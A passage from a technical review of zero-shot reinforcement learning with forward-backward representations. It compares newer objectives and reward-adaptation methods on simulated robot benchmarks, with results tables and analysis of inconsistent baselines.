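| Total | 201.3 | 696.2 | 719.5 | 692.6 | 752.9 |

Plain FB's nine scores add up to only 27% of XQL's total. Cetin and colleagues give FB's total as 22.3, but this appears to be the mean of the nine scores. FB-AWARE's total is 96% of XQL's and 104% of IQL's. Almost all of its gain over FB comes from changes to training, mainly in how the policy learns. The further gain from auto-regressive features is within the margin of error.

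The total doesn't show how far FB-AWARE fell behind XQL on Hopper. With medium-expert data, FB-AWARE scored 62.2 and XQL scored 111.2. Copying the 10% of trajectories with the highest return scored 110.9, so the data contained expert behaviour that FB-AWARE largely failed to reproduce. FB-AWARE did better than XQL on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which makes up for most of the gap in the total.

The gap is similar on Kitchen. On its "partial" dataset, FB-AWARE scored 52.5, XQL 73.7 and IQL 46.3. On the "mixed" dataset, FB-AWARE scored 53.5, XQL 62.5 and IQL 51.0. Plain FB scored 4 on "partial" and 5 on "mixed".

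Cetin and colleagues tuned some settings for each environment. The reward-trained baselines had been tuned this way too, so the comparison is fair, but the tuning needed rewards. The benchmark also gives each locomotion body only one reward, the same one that the recorded agents were pursuing. It therefore shows that a generalist agent can match specialists on their own task, but not how well the agent generalises.

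### Tasks that did and did not contribute data

To test other tasks, Cetin and colleagues used MOOD, a dataset that pools the training runs of several TD3 agents. For Walker, these agents had learned to stand, walk, run and spin. They then tested zero-shot agents on these "in-dataset" tasks and on four others (flipping, marching, reaching up with a leg and doing a pull-up) for which nobody had trained an agent. The table compares results with MOOD and RND data, averaged over tasks and five seeds.

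| Environment | Tasks | FB, RND | FB-AW, RND | FB, MOOD | FB-AW, MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | In MOOD | 489 | 424 | 618 | 749 |
| Cheetah | Not in MOOD | 638 | 572 | 541 | 661 |
| Quadruped | In MOOD | 564 | 539 | 433 | 809 |
| Quadruped | Not in MOOD | 424 | 356 | 268 | 539 |
| Walker | In MOOD | 682 | 542 | 607 | 849 |
| Walker | Not in MOOD | 422 | 331 | 397 | 609 |
| Humanoid | In MOOD | – | – | 7 | 597 |
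| Humanoid | Not in MOOD | – | – | 58 | 436 |

In Cetin and colleagues' averages, plain FB did worse with MOOD than with RND on both sets of Walker and Quadruped tasks, although they write that MOOD produces much better models whatever the algorithm. Plain FB seems unable to make good use of expert behaviour, whereas with advantage weighting, the same data gave the highest returns in the table.

Agents may earn lower returns on tasks outside MOOD because those tasks are harder, not because the agents generalise poorly. The RND results help to check this, because nobody collected that data for any of these tasks. On Walker, plain FB trained on RND data earned 62% as much on the outside tasks as on the inside ones. FB-AW trained on MOOD earned 72%, so there is no sign of a penalty for tasks that contributed no data. On Cheetah, however, the ratio fell from 131% with RND to 88% with MOOD.

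Much of the drop comes from a task that requires Cheetah to stand upright on its back leg. FB-AW scored 419 when trained on MOOD, while plain FB scored 732 with the same data and 781 with RND. All of MOOD's Cheetah agents had learned to walk or run, so the data probably contained little standing for the policy to imitate. On Cheetah's headstand, FB-AW scored 850, while a Laplacian successor-feature agent with the same advantage weighting scored only 7, although the two were close on the in-dataset tasks. The Laplacian agent's features represent the behaviour in the dataset, so they are probably a poor basis for tasks that no agent in the dataset had practised.

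### The Control Suite humanoid

Advantage weighting had its largest effect on Humanoid, the DeepMind Control Suite's simulated human body. These agents had no human motion-capture data to learn from. With MOOD data, plain FB scored 10 for walking, 8 for standing and 2 for running, while FB-AW scored 794, 720 and 277.

Cetin and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. Advantage weighting with FB's original way of estimating $F$ gave a walking return of 678, while the improved estimates of $F$ alone had left it near zero. The main problem was therefore the policy's tendency to choose unfamiliar actions, and fixing it was enough to produce a working agent.

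Humanoid is missing from the RND columns because its RND data contain too little exploration. Even a TD3 agent trained on a single reward struggles to learn from them, and changing the policy can't make up for behaviour missing from the data.

### Why advantage weighting hurts on RND data

On RND data, advantage weighting reduced the average return by 4% to 22% in all six comparable rows of the table. RND explores for novelty, so few of its actions are good for any particular task. A policy that mostly imitates them, even selectively, will miss better actions that could have been found using $F$. Cetin and colleagues note that conservative reward-trained agents also did worse than plain TD3 on such data.

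The bell-curve policy may be part of the problem. BREEZE also favours recorded actions, yet it beat plain FB on the RND buffer in all three environments. A version of BREEZE with a bell-curve policy did worse than FB on Quadruped. When an explorer has tried many different actions in similar states, a bell curve has to average over them, but a diffusion model can represent the good ones separately.

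Jaco is an exception, since changes to training that included advantage weighting more than doubled FB's return on RND data there. The changes to $F$ may account for some of the gain. Someone without rewards during pretraining can at least check how the data were collected. Advantage weighting is a sensible default for data from agents that were pursuing a goal, and plain FB for data from agents that were exploring, though the Jaco result shows that this rule is not reliable.

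### The dispute over poor FB results

Two groups that introduced competing methods in 2024 reported very poor results for FB. Seohong Park and colleagues proposed HILP, which learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. Kevin Frans and colleagues proposed FRE, which uses a mixture of randomly generated rewards to pretrain policies and an encoder that recognises a reward from a few scored states. Cetin and colleagues, two of whom had developed FB, attribute its poor results to a lack of offline techniques rather than a flaw in the representation.

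Their own experiments support this well for narrow data. FB and FB-AW learn the same kind of representation, but FB's total score on D4RL is 201 and FB-AW's is 696. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen also found that plain FB failed on D4RL, and that penalizing unfamiliar actions recovered much of the lost performance.

This doesn't make the earlier tests unfair, because they used FB roughly as its developers had published it, and that method does fail on such data. But how badly it fails depends on the implementation. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, plain FB scored 3 in the experiments of Jeen, Bewley and Cullen and 92 in those of Cetin and colleagues. Because scores for nominally the same method can differ this much, a single low score is weak evidence about FB itself.

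The explanation is less complete for exploratory data, where offline techniques should matter less. In the full-buffer tests of Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, HILP still averaged 621 on Walker and 560 on Quadruped, compared with 542 and 531 for plain FB. BREEZE, which is built on FB, averaged 614 and 620. FB can therefore compete with HILP on these data too, but it needed new networks and a diffusion policy to do so.

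## Do other training objectives raise zero-shot returns?

Researchers judge a zero-shot agent by its average return on a set of test tasks, but they don't usually train it to maximise that average. Ollivier points out that nobody knows the test tasks during pretraining, so each method optimises something else, such as FB's low-rank model of long-run transitions. Several groups have proposed new objectives since 2024, and most report higher returns than FB. These gains are hard to interpret because FB's scores vary so much between experiments. Only one of the experiments below includes a reward-trained agent.

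### Maximising the average return directly

If rewards come from a distribution $\beta$ and episodes start in a random state $s_0$, the average that researchers report is, in discounted form,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_r^{\pi_{z_r}}(s_0)\big],$$

where $V$ is the return to expect from that state. A designer who doesn't know $\beta$ can still train on a guess, known as a prior. FRE, for example, practises on rewards produced by random neural networks, and Ollivier notes that it's unclear how much the results depend on this choice.

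Ollivier proved that for some less specific priors the designer can optimise the average without drawing any rewards. With white-noise rewards and a task vector from linear regression, maximising the average return is the same as minimising

$$L(\varphi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{s}d_z(s)\,\varphi(s)^{\top}z\Big],\qquad z\sim N(0,C^{-1}),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^{\top}],$$

where $d_z$ is the discounted distribution of states that $\pi_z$ visits. An algorithm for this loss draws a random $z$, improves $\pi_z$ on the reward $\varphi^{\top}z$, estimates which states $\pi_z$ visits, and adjusts the features to raise $\varphi^{\top}z$ in those states. The matrix $C$ prevents the features from lowering the loss just by growing larger. VISR, the 2019 method from *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, follows almost the same steps with a different normalisation,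 although its developers designed it to make behaviours distinguishable.

The result depends on the prior. For example, suppose an agent on the clock face has one feature, the data cover the ring evenly and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The agent can only seek high or low values of this feature, so among features scaled to a mean square of 1, the loss favours the one with the largest difference between its highest and lowest values. This difference is 2.8 for a cosine and 4.9 for a feature that is positive at one position, negative at another and zero elsewhere. The agent's return on white-noise rewards is therefore 73% higher with the second feature, although that feature contains no information about the other ten positions.

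Ollivier warns that dense random rewards can produce such narrow features. One alternative is a prior under which consecutive states tend to have similar rewards. The scaling then depends mainly on how much the feature changes per step. With data from random steps forward and back, the cosine's difference is about 5.5 and the two-position feature's is at most 3.5, so the cosine does better. Ollivier also derives a loss for rewards at a few random goals and suggests mixing priors, since a mixture is more likely to cover the real tasks. He argues for direct training with proofs and algorithms, not measured returns.

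### Features from distances and predictions

The other new objectives still use a substitute for average return. HILP treats recorded states as possible goals and trains its features so that $-\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert$ is the value of travelling from $s$ to $g$ with a reward of −1 per step. On the clock face, positions 0 and 3 should be three units apart and positions 0 and 6 six units apart. No set of points in ordinary space can match all the distances between positions, but a natural compromise is to space the positions evenly around a circle, which gives the cosine and sine features again.

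PSM (Proto Successor Measure), which Siddhant Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024, factorises successor measures as FB does, but for a fixed set of policies, each defined by a code. Because these policies don't change during training, PSM avoids FB's problem of a learning target that shifts as the policies change.

Marco Bagatella and colleagues proposed TD-JEPA in 2025. It learns by predicting features of future states instead of the states themselves. One network predicts forward over many steps and another predicts backward.

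RLDP (regularised latent dynamics prediction) comes from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*. It also predicts features, but only over a short sequence of recorded actions, so its feature training involves no policy. Starting from $h_0=\varphi(s_0)$, a network predicts each $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and the recorded action. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert h_t-\bar\varphi(s_t)\rVert^2\Big]+\lambda\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^{\top}]-I\big\rVert^2,$$

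where $\bar\varphi$ is a slowly updated copy of the feature network. The first term alone has a trivial solution, because features that never change are perfectly predictable. RLDP's developers found that training on this term didn't collapse completely, but the features of different states became steadily more alike. The second term penalises this by pushing the features to be orthogonal to each other and equally large. A weight of $\lambda=0.01$ was enough to stop the features from converging, and the number of predicted steps made little difference to returns.

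RLDP then freezes the features and trains the successor features and policies. This second stage also affects returns. Its standard version uses FB's successor-measure loss with $B$ held fixed. Training the network to predict each successor feature separately instead, with the same frozen features, lowered the average return on Quadruped from 613 to 270 but hardly changed it on Cheetah.

### RLDP, PSM and HILP on the Control Suite

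RLDP's developers tested these methods on RND data with four seeds, using the final version of each agent. In the first comparison, every method used a task vector of 512 numbers. In the second, RLDP used the best of five vector lengths for each environment, and the other methods used the lengths that earlier work had found best. The table shows averages over the four tasks in each environment.

| Agent | Length of task vector | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Maze |
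|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 512 | 764 | 377 | 554 | 610 |
| PSM | 512 | 712 | 434 | 546 | 629 |
| RLDP | 512 | 624 | 436 | 613 | 671 |
| Laplacian | Best | 137 | 317 | 601 | 501 |
| HILP | Best | 348 | 194 | 290 | 308 |
| FB | Best | 595 | 586 | 569 | 427 |
| PSM | Best | 689 | 626 | 619 | 514 |
| RLDP | Best | 621 | 610 | 613 | 671 |

With equal lengths, the averages are similar: 576 for FB, 580 for PSM and 586 for RLDP. With the chosen lengths, RLDP averages 629, 3% more than PSM and 16% more than FB. This comparison favors RLDP because its length was chosen by its return on the test tasks, which a user without rewards could not do. The results still show that a fairly simple prediction loss can match more complicated objectives, and that prediction in feature space works better than the results of Touati and colleagues suggested. Their next-features agent returned only 30 on Walker's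 walk task with RND data, compared with about 780 for RLDP, though RLDP also trained for longer.

The comparison with FB is strongly affected by its return of 977 on Walker's flip task, which it got with a task vector of 512 numbers. With the other vector length, FB's return was 206, and Touati and colleagues reported 578. Their agent had a vector of 50 numbers and trained for a million steps, while RLDP trained for five million in total. The longer vector and extra training changed FB's returns on the other Walker tasks by only about 3% at most, so it seems unlikely that they would raise its flip return from 578 to 977. A copying error is possible, but 977 doesn't match any other entry in the tables, so I can't trace it to one.

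It's therefore safer not to treat 977 as evidence that FB can learn to flip well. Replacing it with the original 578 would lower FB's overall average from 576 to 551 and increase RLDP's lead from less than 2% to about 6%.

None of these tests includes an agent trained on the task's reward. The paper introducing RLDP also tests it on a simulated humanoid and again describes its returns as competitive with those of the older features.

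### When the data cover few behaviours

RLDP's advantage over FB is larger on D4RL. The test covered the medium and medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with ten seeds per method. Every policy had to stay close to the recorded actions, so the test mainly compares the features. RLDP's six scores add up to 445, compared with 383 for HILP, 294 for FB and 276 for PSM.

The RLDP paper reports a statistically significant gain over FB on all six datasets, but this can't be right for Hopper's medium data, where RLDP scores 44.9 and FB scores 43.8, with standard deviations across seeds of 13.1 and 6.7. The gains on the other five datasets are much larger.

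They attribute FB's weakness to the unfamiliar actions in its training target. To test this, they trained features with different combinations of losses on the three medium-expert datasets, using four seeds.

| Loss for the features | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty only | 51 | 56 | 95 |
| Prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 |
| FB's loss only | 64 | 59 | 89 |
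| FB's loss and penalty | 55 | 50 | 37 |
| Prediction and penalty (RLDP) | 89 | 76 | 101 |
| All three | 89 | 49 | 27 |

Combining prediction with the penalty clearly works best overall. But FB's loss alone did better than prediction alone on two of the three datasets, so the results don't show that FB's loss is harmful on its own. The problem on Walker2d appeared when FB's loss was combined with the penalty, and weighting the two terms equally may have been a poor choice.

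The scores for the penalty alone are also surprising, because the agent scored 95 on Walker2d even though this loss gives the features no information about how the robot moves. The recorded agents were already pursuing the test task, so the pull towards their actions may account for much of that score.

These tests don't include a reward-trained agent either. A rough comparison is possible on Hopper's medium-expert data, where RLDP scores 77.2, which is 69% of the score Cetin and colleagues list for the reward-trained agent XQL. FB-AWARE reaches 56% of XQL's score.

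### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues remove FB's moving target. In their one-step FB, the forward network no longer receives $z$ as an input, and the training target uses the next recorded action instead of the one the policy would choose. The networks therefore factorise the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that recorded the data.

For a new reward, $F(s,a)^{\top}z_r$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ and then behaving like the recorded agent. One-step FB picks actions for which this estimate is high, which is a single step of policy improvement. Taking only one step makes learning easier, but the policy may not be optimal even if the networks are exact.

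For example, suppose the recorded agent on the clock face steps back, stays or steps forward at random. The reward is 1 at position 3 and −2 at position 4, and $\gamma=0.9$. The best policy is to go to position 3 and stay there, which has a value of 10 once the agent arrives. But an agent that stays at position 3 for one step and then moves randomly has a value of about −0.4, because it often wanders into position 4. One-step FB therefore keeps away from both positions and gets no reward. If the penalty were at position 5 instead, one-step FB would find the best policy.

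On a test environment with three states, one-step FB matched its target with errors of at most $10^{-7}$, while FB's predicted successor measures still had an error of about 0.04. This comparison is a little unfair because one-step FB has an easier target, so performance on larger tasks is a better test.

Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with FB and five other zero-shot methods in ten domains. Four domains come from ExORL with RND data, and six come from OGBench, where a simulated ant walks through mazes and a robot arm moves objects. They trained each method for a million steps with eight seeds, or for half a million steps with four seeds in domains that use images. The table includes ICVF, an older method that learns features from a value function for reaching many goals. ExORL scores are average returns, and OGBench scores are percentages of successful episodes.

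| Domain | HILP | TD-JEPA | ICVF | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 393 | 316 | 619 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 116 | 185 | 187 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 352 | 461 | 546 | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco | 20 | 13 | 23 | 10 | 22 |
| Ant, large maze | 34 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 30 |
| Ant, maze with teleports | 19 | 4 | 29 | 16 | 11 |
| Arm, single cube | 30 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm, several objects | 19 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
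| Single cube, from images | 8 | 13 | – | 12 | 14 |
| Several objects, from images | 4 | 11 | – | 13 | 16 |

One-step FB did better than FB in eight of the ten domains. The abstract gives the average gain as 24%, but the main text gives it as 1.4 times. Averaging the ratio of One-step FB's score to FB's across the domains gives a gain of 43%, which agrees with the main text. Most of that gain comes from Quadruped and Jaco, and without them the average is 18%.

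HILP was the best method for the robot arm when the input was numerical states, with success rates of 30% and 19% compared with 2% and 6% for FB. Zheng and colleagues suggest that HILP and ICVF benefit from learning something like a distance to the goal, because every OGBench task involves reaching a goal. When the input was images, HILP scored lower than FB. TD-JEPA clearly beat FB only on Quadruped, and it did worse than FB on Walker and Cheetah. All these scores come from reimplementations by the developers of a competing method, so they may understate how well HILP and TD-JEPA perform with their own settings.

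Most success rates on OGBench are low enough to show plenty of room for improvement, even without a reward-trained agent as a reference. Such an agent would have been more informative for the ExORL robots, but the comparison includes only pretrained agents.

### Choosing which tasks to practise

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) changed the tasks used to train the policies instead of the features. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, they argue that random task vectors make poor training tasks because most of them barely distinguish between the robot's possible behaviours.

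Let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the discounted sum of features that policy $\pi$ collects from the start of an episode, so that its return on task $z$ is $\psi^{\pi\top}z$. If $z$ is a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the variance of the return across policies is on average

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\psi^{\pi\top}z)\big]=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of $\psi^{\pi}$. The laws of physics limit what the robot can do, so they assume that extra dimensions add less and less variation, and the average falls towards zero as $d$ grows. The differences between good and bad policies then become small compared with the noise in training.

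The proposed remedy derives task vectors from the data. The algorithm samples 10,000 random segments of recorded trajectories, adds up the discounted features in each segment and scales each sum to length 1. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to these vectors and draws training tasks from the mixture. For example, a segment in which the robot moves forward produces a task that rewards the features of moving forward.

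Bendib and colleagues tested this on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped with RND data, task vectors of 50 numbers and five seeds. It improved returns in 13 of 15 comparisons across different features, by 20% on average. The table compares ways to choose the training tasks.

| Source of training tasks | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 560 | 464 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 488 | 482 | 421 |
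| Pieces of trajectories | 579 | 512 | 678 |
| Distribution fitted to the pieces | 611 | 579 | 704 |

As the task vector grew to 1,000 numbers, agents trained on random directions nearly failed on Walker and Cheetah, while the new method stayed fairly stable. This result is stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem's factor of $1/d$ disappears when every task vector is multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. FB implementations commonly do this, and it doesn't change which policy is best.

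However, random directions alone are a weaker baseline than the usual mixture of random directions and task vectors taken from recorded states. Touati and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both take half of their task vectors from recorded states. The RLDP experiments also used such a mixture, and FB got good Walker returns in them with task vectors of 512 numbers, which suggests that long task vectors don't always cause failure. Part of the 20% difference may therefore disappear in a comparison with an agent trained on the mixture.

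Ollivier suggested training FB's policies directly on the projected reward. In these experiments, Bendib and colleagues did so by freezing FB's features and training new policies, and they report a slight improvement over standard FB.

### How much FB's own scores vary

All these papers except Ollivier's measure gains over some version of FB, but they report different returns for FB. The next table shows FB's average returns in experiments that all used RND data and the same four tasks per robot.

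| Experiment | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touati and colleagues | 654 | 513 | 606 |
| BREEZE | 661 | – | 671 |
| RLDP, 512 numbers | 764 | 377 | 554 |
| RLDP, best length | 595 | 586 | 569 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 400 | 271 | 246 |

FB's Walker average ranges from 400 to 764, or to 661 excluding the row with the doubtful flip result. Some of the variation comes from how researchers report results. The BREEZE experiments report scores from the best version during training, which raises them, while Zheng and colleagues average the last three tests.

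This probably doesn't explain a drop from 606 to 246 on Quadruped. Zheng and colleagues trained for as many steps as Touati and colleagues and gave their agents ten times as many reward labels. Because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results, they rewrote every method themselves, which makes their comparison more internally consistent. But their version of FB seems considerably weaker than the original.

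Whether one-step FB outperforms FB can depend on which FB results are used as the baseline. On Quadruped, one-step FB's return of 645 is 2.6 times FB's return in the same experiment, but 6% above the original FB's and 4% below FB's in the BREEZE experiments. Its returns on Walker and Cheetah are 58% and 74% of the original FB's. One-step FB may be the better algorithm with matched settings, but the evidence doesn't show that it earns higher returns than a well-tuned FB agent.

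Other baselines' scores vary as much across papers. The Laplacian agent averaged 613 on Walker in Touati and colleagues' experiments, 228 in Zheng and colleagues' and 137 in the RLDP experiments. HILP averaged 621 on Walker over four buffers in the BREEZE tests, but 393 and 348 in the two more recent sets of experiments.

### Are the new agents closer to offline TD3?

The new papers use very different baselines, so comparing each method with the original FB agent gives a better idea of progress. That agent averaged 591 across Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped on RND data. On the same tasks, PSM averaged 645 and RLDP 615, each with its best vector length. Behavioural task sampling averaged 631 and one-step FB 467.

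The best of these, PSM, scored 9% higher than the original FB. Touati and colleagues found that FB reached 85% of offline TD3's return on RND data, averaged over these robots and Maze. If FB also reached 85% on the three robots alone, PSM would reach about 93% of TD3's return. This estimate is rough because PSM trained for several times as many steps, and TD3 might also have done better with that much training.

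Only Bendib and colleagues show offline TD3's return in the same experiment. They plot it as a line without printing the values, so the exact fraction is not available. They describe their method as raising returns towards that line, which suggests that a gap remains.

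## How much of the gap does brief adaptation to the reward recover?

A zero-shot agent computes its task vector $z$ once and runs the policy that vector selects, even if the policy earns little return. Someone who can run a few more episodes with the reward can try other task vectors and keep the best, or train the policy a little further. The reported effect on average return ranges from a slight loss to a 50% gain, depending on the method, the robot and who ran the experiment.

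### A better policy in the same family

Searching over $z$ can help only if the pretrained family contains a better policy than the selected one. With $J_r(\pi)$ again denoting the return of $\pi$ on reward $r$, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi_{z_r})=\big[J_r(\pi^*_r)-\max_z J_r(\pi_z)\big]+\big[\max_z J_r(\pi_z)-J_r(\pi_{z_r})\big].$$

The first bracket is the part of the gap that no choice of $z$ can recover, because the family contains no better policy. The second is the selection loss, which a perfect search over $z$ would remove without changing any network.

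On the eight-cell ring from earlier, the entire shortfall was selection loss. The reward was 1 at cell 0 and −1 at cell 1. With two features, the vector computed by regression made the agent alternate between cells −2 and −1, where it earned nothing. Turning that vector by 45 degrees moves the peak of the projected reward one cell to the right, and the agent then alternates between −1 and 0, which is the best possible policy. Regression missed this vector because it fits the reward as closely as possible rather than maximizing return. To improve on the regression vector, a search has to try turns of at least 22.5 degrees, since smaller turns don't change the policy.

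One-step FB has a similar problem on the clock face, where it avoided a reward at position 3 because of the penalty at position 4. The vector for that reward without the penalty would have sent it to position 3 and kept it there. But in the maze with coordinate features, every vector sends the agent to an edge, so no search over $z$ can make it stop in the middle.

### Searching over z with a few episodes

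Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, proposed two ways to search for a better vector. Both start from the computed vector $z_r$ and leave the pretrained networks unchanged. This means adjusting at most a few hundred numbers instead of the millions of weights in the policy network.

The first method, ReLA (residual latent adaptation), learns the part of the Q-function that the projection left out:

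$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)=\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r+Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\varphi^{\top}z_r}(s,a).$$

The pretrained model estimates the first term. The second is the Q-function for the residual reward, which is the true reward minus its projection. ReLA runs the current policy, stores the rewarded transitions, and trains a small network with two layers of 64 units to estimate the second term. It then moves $z$ in the direction that increases the estimated sum of the two terms. In practice, it keeps the successor features in the first term fixed at their values for $z_r$, so the small network must also correct for the change in policy as $z$ moves.

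The second method, LoLA (lookahead latent adaptation), learns no Q-function. It samples several vectors around the current one, runs each policy for $n$ steps from the same starting state, and gives it the score

$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^n\,\hat V_z(s_n).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\hat V_z(s_n)$ is the pretrained model's estimate of the total reward after step $n$, computed from the successor features of $\pi_z$ and the original vector $z_r$. Each update uses ten runs, five from each of two starting states. LoLA compares each run's score with the average of the other scores from the same starting state and moves $z$ towards the vectors that scored better. If five vectors score 40, 50, 60, 50 and 50, the third gets a weight of $60-47.5=12.5$.

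Comparing vectors from the same starting state prevents one from seeming better only because it started in a favorable pose. But unlike ReLA, it requires the experimenter to return the robot to an arbitrary earlier state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a physical robot.

The pretrained value estimate mattered little for LoLA. With $\gamma=0.98$, its weight is 0.13 for a run of 100 steps and 0.006 for a run of 250. Starting from $z_r$ mattered more. Without it, returns began lower and took much longer to catch up, if they did at all.

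### What 300 episodes gained

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 19 tasks with Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and Maze, starting from FB, HILP and PSM agents trained on RND data. They also tested 45 tasks on a simulated human body, starting from FB-CPR. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) had trained that model in a simulator while pushing its policies towards recorded human motion (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*).

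Adaptation ran for 300 episodes with five seeds and raised returns by 10 to 30% on the Control Suite tasks and by 40 to 50% on the humanoid. After 20 episodes, LoLA had already gained about 10% on the Control Suite and about 40% on the humanoid. Humanoid episodes last 300 steps, so 20 episodes are 6,000 steps of experience.

LoLA improved steadily in every environment. ReLA's return on the Control Suite fell at first, mostly in Maze, where TD3-based methods generally struggled to learn online. After 300 episodes the two methods had similar returns there, although ReLA had moved much further from $z_r$. Quite different vectors can therefore select about equally good policies.

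The two methods differ far more in computation than in return. LoLA processed about 2,200 environment steps per second and ReLA about 14. At those speeds, 300 Control Suite episodes take LoLA a little over two minutes and ReLA almost six hours.

These results are slightly optimistic because Sikchi and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported those with the best returns across tasks. The 300 episodes don't include that search. A user with a new reward would have to assume that the same settings still work.

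### How much of the gap is left?

Sikchi and colleagues measured gains relative to the zero-shot policy, not a reward-trained agent, so estimating the remaining gap requires combining their results with those of another study. Touati and colleagues found that FB reached 85% of offline TD3's return on RND data. A 10% improvement on that return would bring it to about 94%, closing more than half the gap, and an 18% improvement would close it. However, the adapted agent has collected new data with the reward, so online TD3 would be the fairer comparison, and it is harder to match on some tasks.

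On the humanoid, Tirinzoni and colleagues report an average return of 152 for FB-CPR and 250 for TD3 trained separately on each reward. A gain of 40 to 50% would raise FB-CPR's return to between 212 and 228, or 85 to 91% of TD3's. This assumes that the percentage applies to the average return and that Sikchi and colleagues adapted the smaller of the two versions of FB-CPR that Tirinzoni and colleagues trained.

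*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* later tested ReLA and LoLA again and found smaller gains. It compared them with FB and with its own method, ZOL, on 16 tasks with RND data. The table averages the paper's returns over the four tasks in each environment.

| Environment | FB | ReLA | LoLA | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 809 | 671 | 793 | 822 |
| Cheetah | 459 | 448 | 513 | 513 |
| Quadruped | 441 | 567 | 481 | 480 |
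| Maze | 662 | 658 | 681 | 695 |
| All 16 tasks | 593 | 586 | 617 | 627 |

LoLA gained 4% over FB, which would close roughly a quarter of a 15% gap. ReLA lost 1% on average, with a gain of 28% on Quadruped and a loss of 17% on Walker. LoLA also lost a little on Walker, so its steady improvement in the original tests may not carry over to other implementations.

The repeat may understate what LoLA can do. It comes from the developers of a competing method, and their description of LoLA includes TD3 settings and an optional residual network that the original algorithm doesn't have. There was also little room for improvement, because FB already scored between 876 and 982 on three of the four Walker tasks.

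### Choosing z without new episodes

ZOL looks for a better vector using only the recorded data. Suppose a policy would spend 3% of its time in a region that makes up 1% of the data. Rewards recorded there should then count three times as much in an estimate of that policy's return. FB provides these weights:

$$w_z(s)\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[F(s_0,\pi_z(s_0),z)\big]^{\top}B(s),\qquad \hat J(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[w_z(s)\,(r(s)-\bar r)\big],$$

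where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. The algorithm makes the weights positive, rescales them to average 1, and then adjusts $z$ for 100 or 200 steps to raise $\hat J$. Penalties discourage extreme weights and vectors far from $z_r$. No network changes, so ZOL still counts as zero-shot under the definition of Zheng and colleagues.

Putting the first formula into the second shows what this can and can't fix. Before the algorithm adjusts the weights, the estimate is

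$$\hat J(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[F(s_0,\pi_z(s_0),z)\big]^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[B\,(r-\bar r)\big].$$

ZOL uses the reward only through its task vector, so it essentially maximises FB's prediction of the return. With exact networks, $z_r$ would already be the best choice. ZOL can correct some training errors, but it gets little information about any part of the reward that $B$ fails to express. On the eight-cell ring with two features, ZOL with this unadjusted estimate would keep the useless vector, whereas LoLA could find the better one because it observes the actual rewards.

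ZOL averages 627 on the Control Suite, 6% above FB, but with settings chosen separately for each task. In a sweep over 72 combinations of settings, the average for each setting value was between 594 and 596, less than 1% above FB. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing settings for each task, which requires trying them with the reward. On OGBench, ZOL raised the average success rate from 45% to 47%, while LoLA reached 42% and ReLA 39%.

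On the humanoid, the measured gain depends heavily on how the results are averaged. Over the 45 tasks, ZOL raised FB-CPR's average return from 164 to 169, or from about 66% to 68% of the TD3 return that Tirinzoni and colleagues report. Returns fell on 14 tasks. On one task, in which the humanoid must raise one hand and keep the other low, the return rose from 43 to 241, which accounts for about four fifths of the total gain.

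The average return rose by 3%, but the average of the 45 percentage changes is 41%. Tasks that started near zero cause most of this difference. For example, one rotation task went from 2 to 19, a gain of 832% that adds very little return. If the 40 to 50% gain that Sikchi and colleagues report for the humanoid is also an average of percentage changes, their adapted model could be well below the 85 to 91% of TD3's performance estimated above.

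### Changing the policy itself

Training all the policy's weights could in principle recover what the family lacks as well as the selection loss, but it's easier to get wrong. Sikchi and colleagues tried it with TD3, starting from the zero-shot policy and training a new Q-network from scratch. Returns fell much further at first than when they changed only $z$. On the humanoid, the agent unlearned its behaviour within a few steps and did not recover quickly, probably because the new Q-network starts out inaccurate and such a complicated body gives the policy many ways to exploit its errors.

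ReLA sped up recovery by keeping the pretrained value estimate and learning only a correction to it. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea in its method, DVFB. Fine-tuning starts by computing $z$ as usual. It then trains a new Q-network on a transformed version of the task's reward, while the policy maximises a weighted sum of the new value and the old FB value. The old value guides the policy while the new network is still learning.

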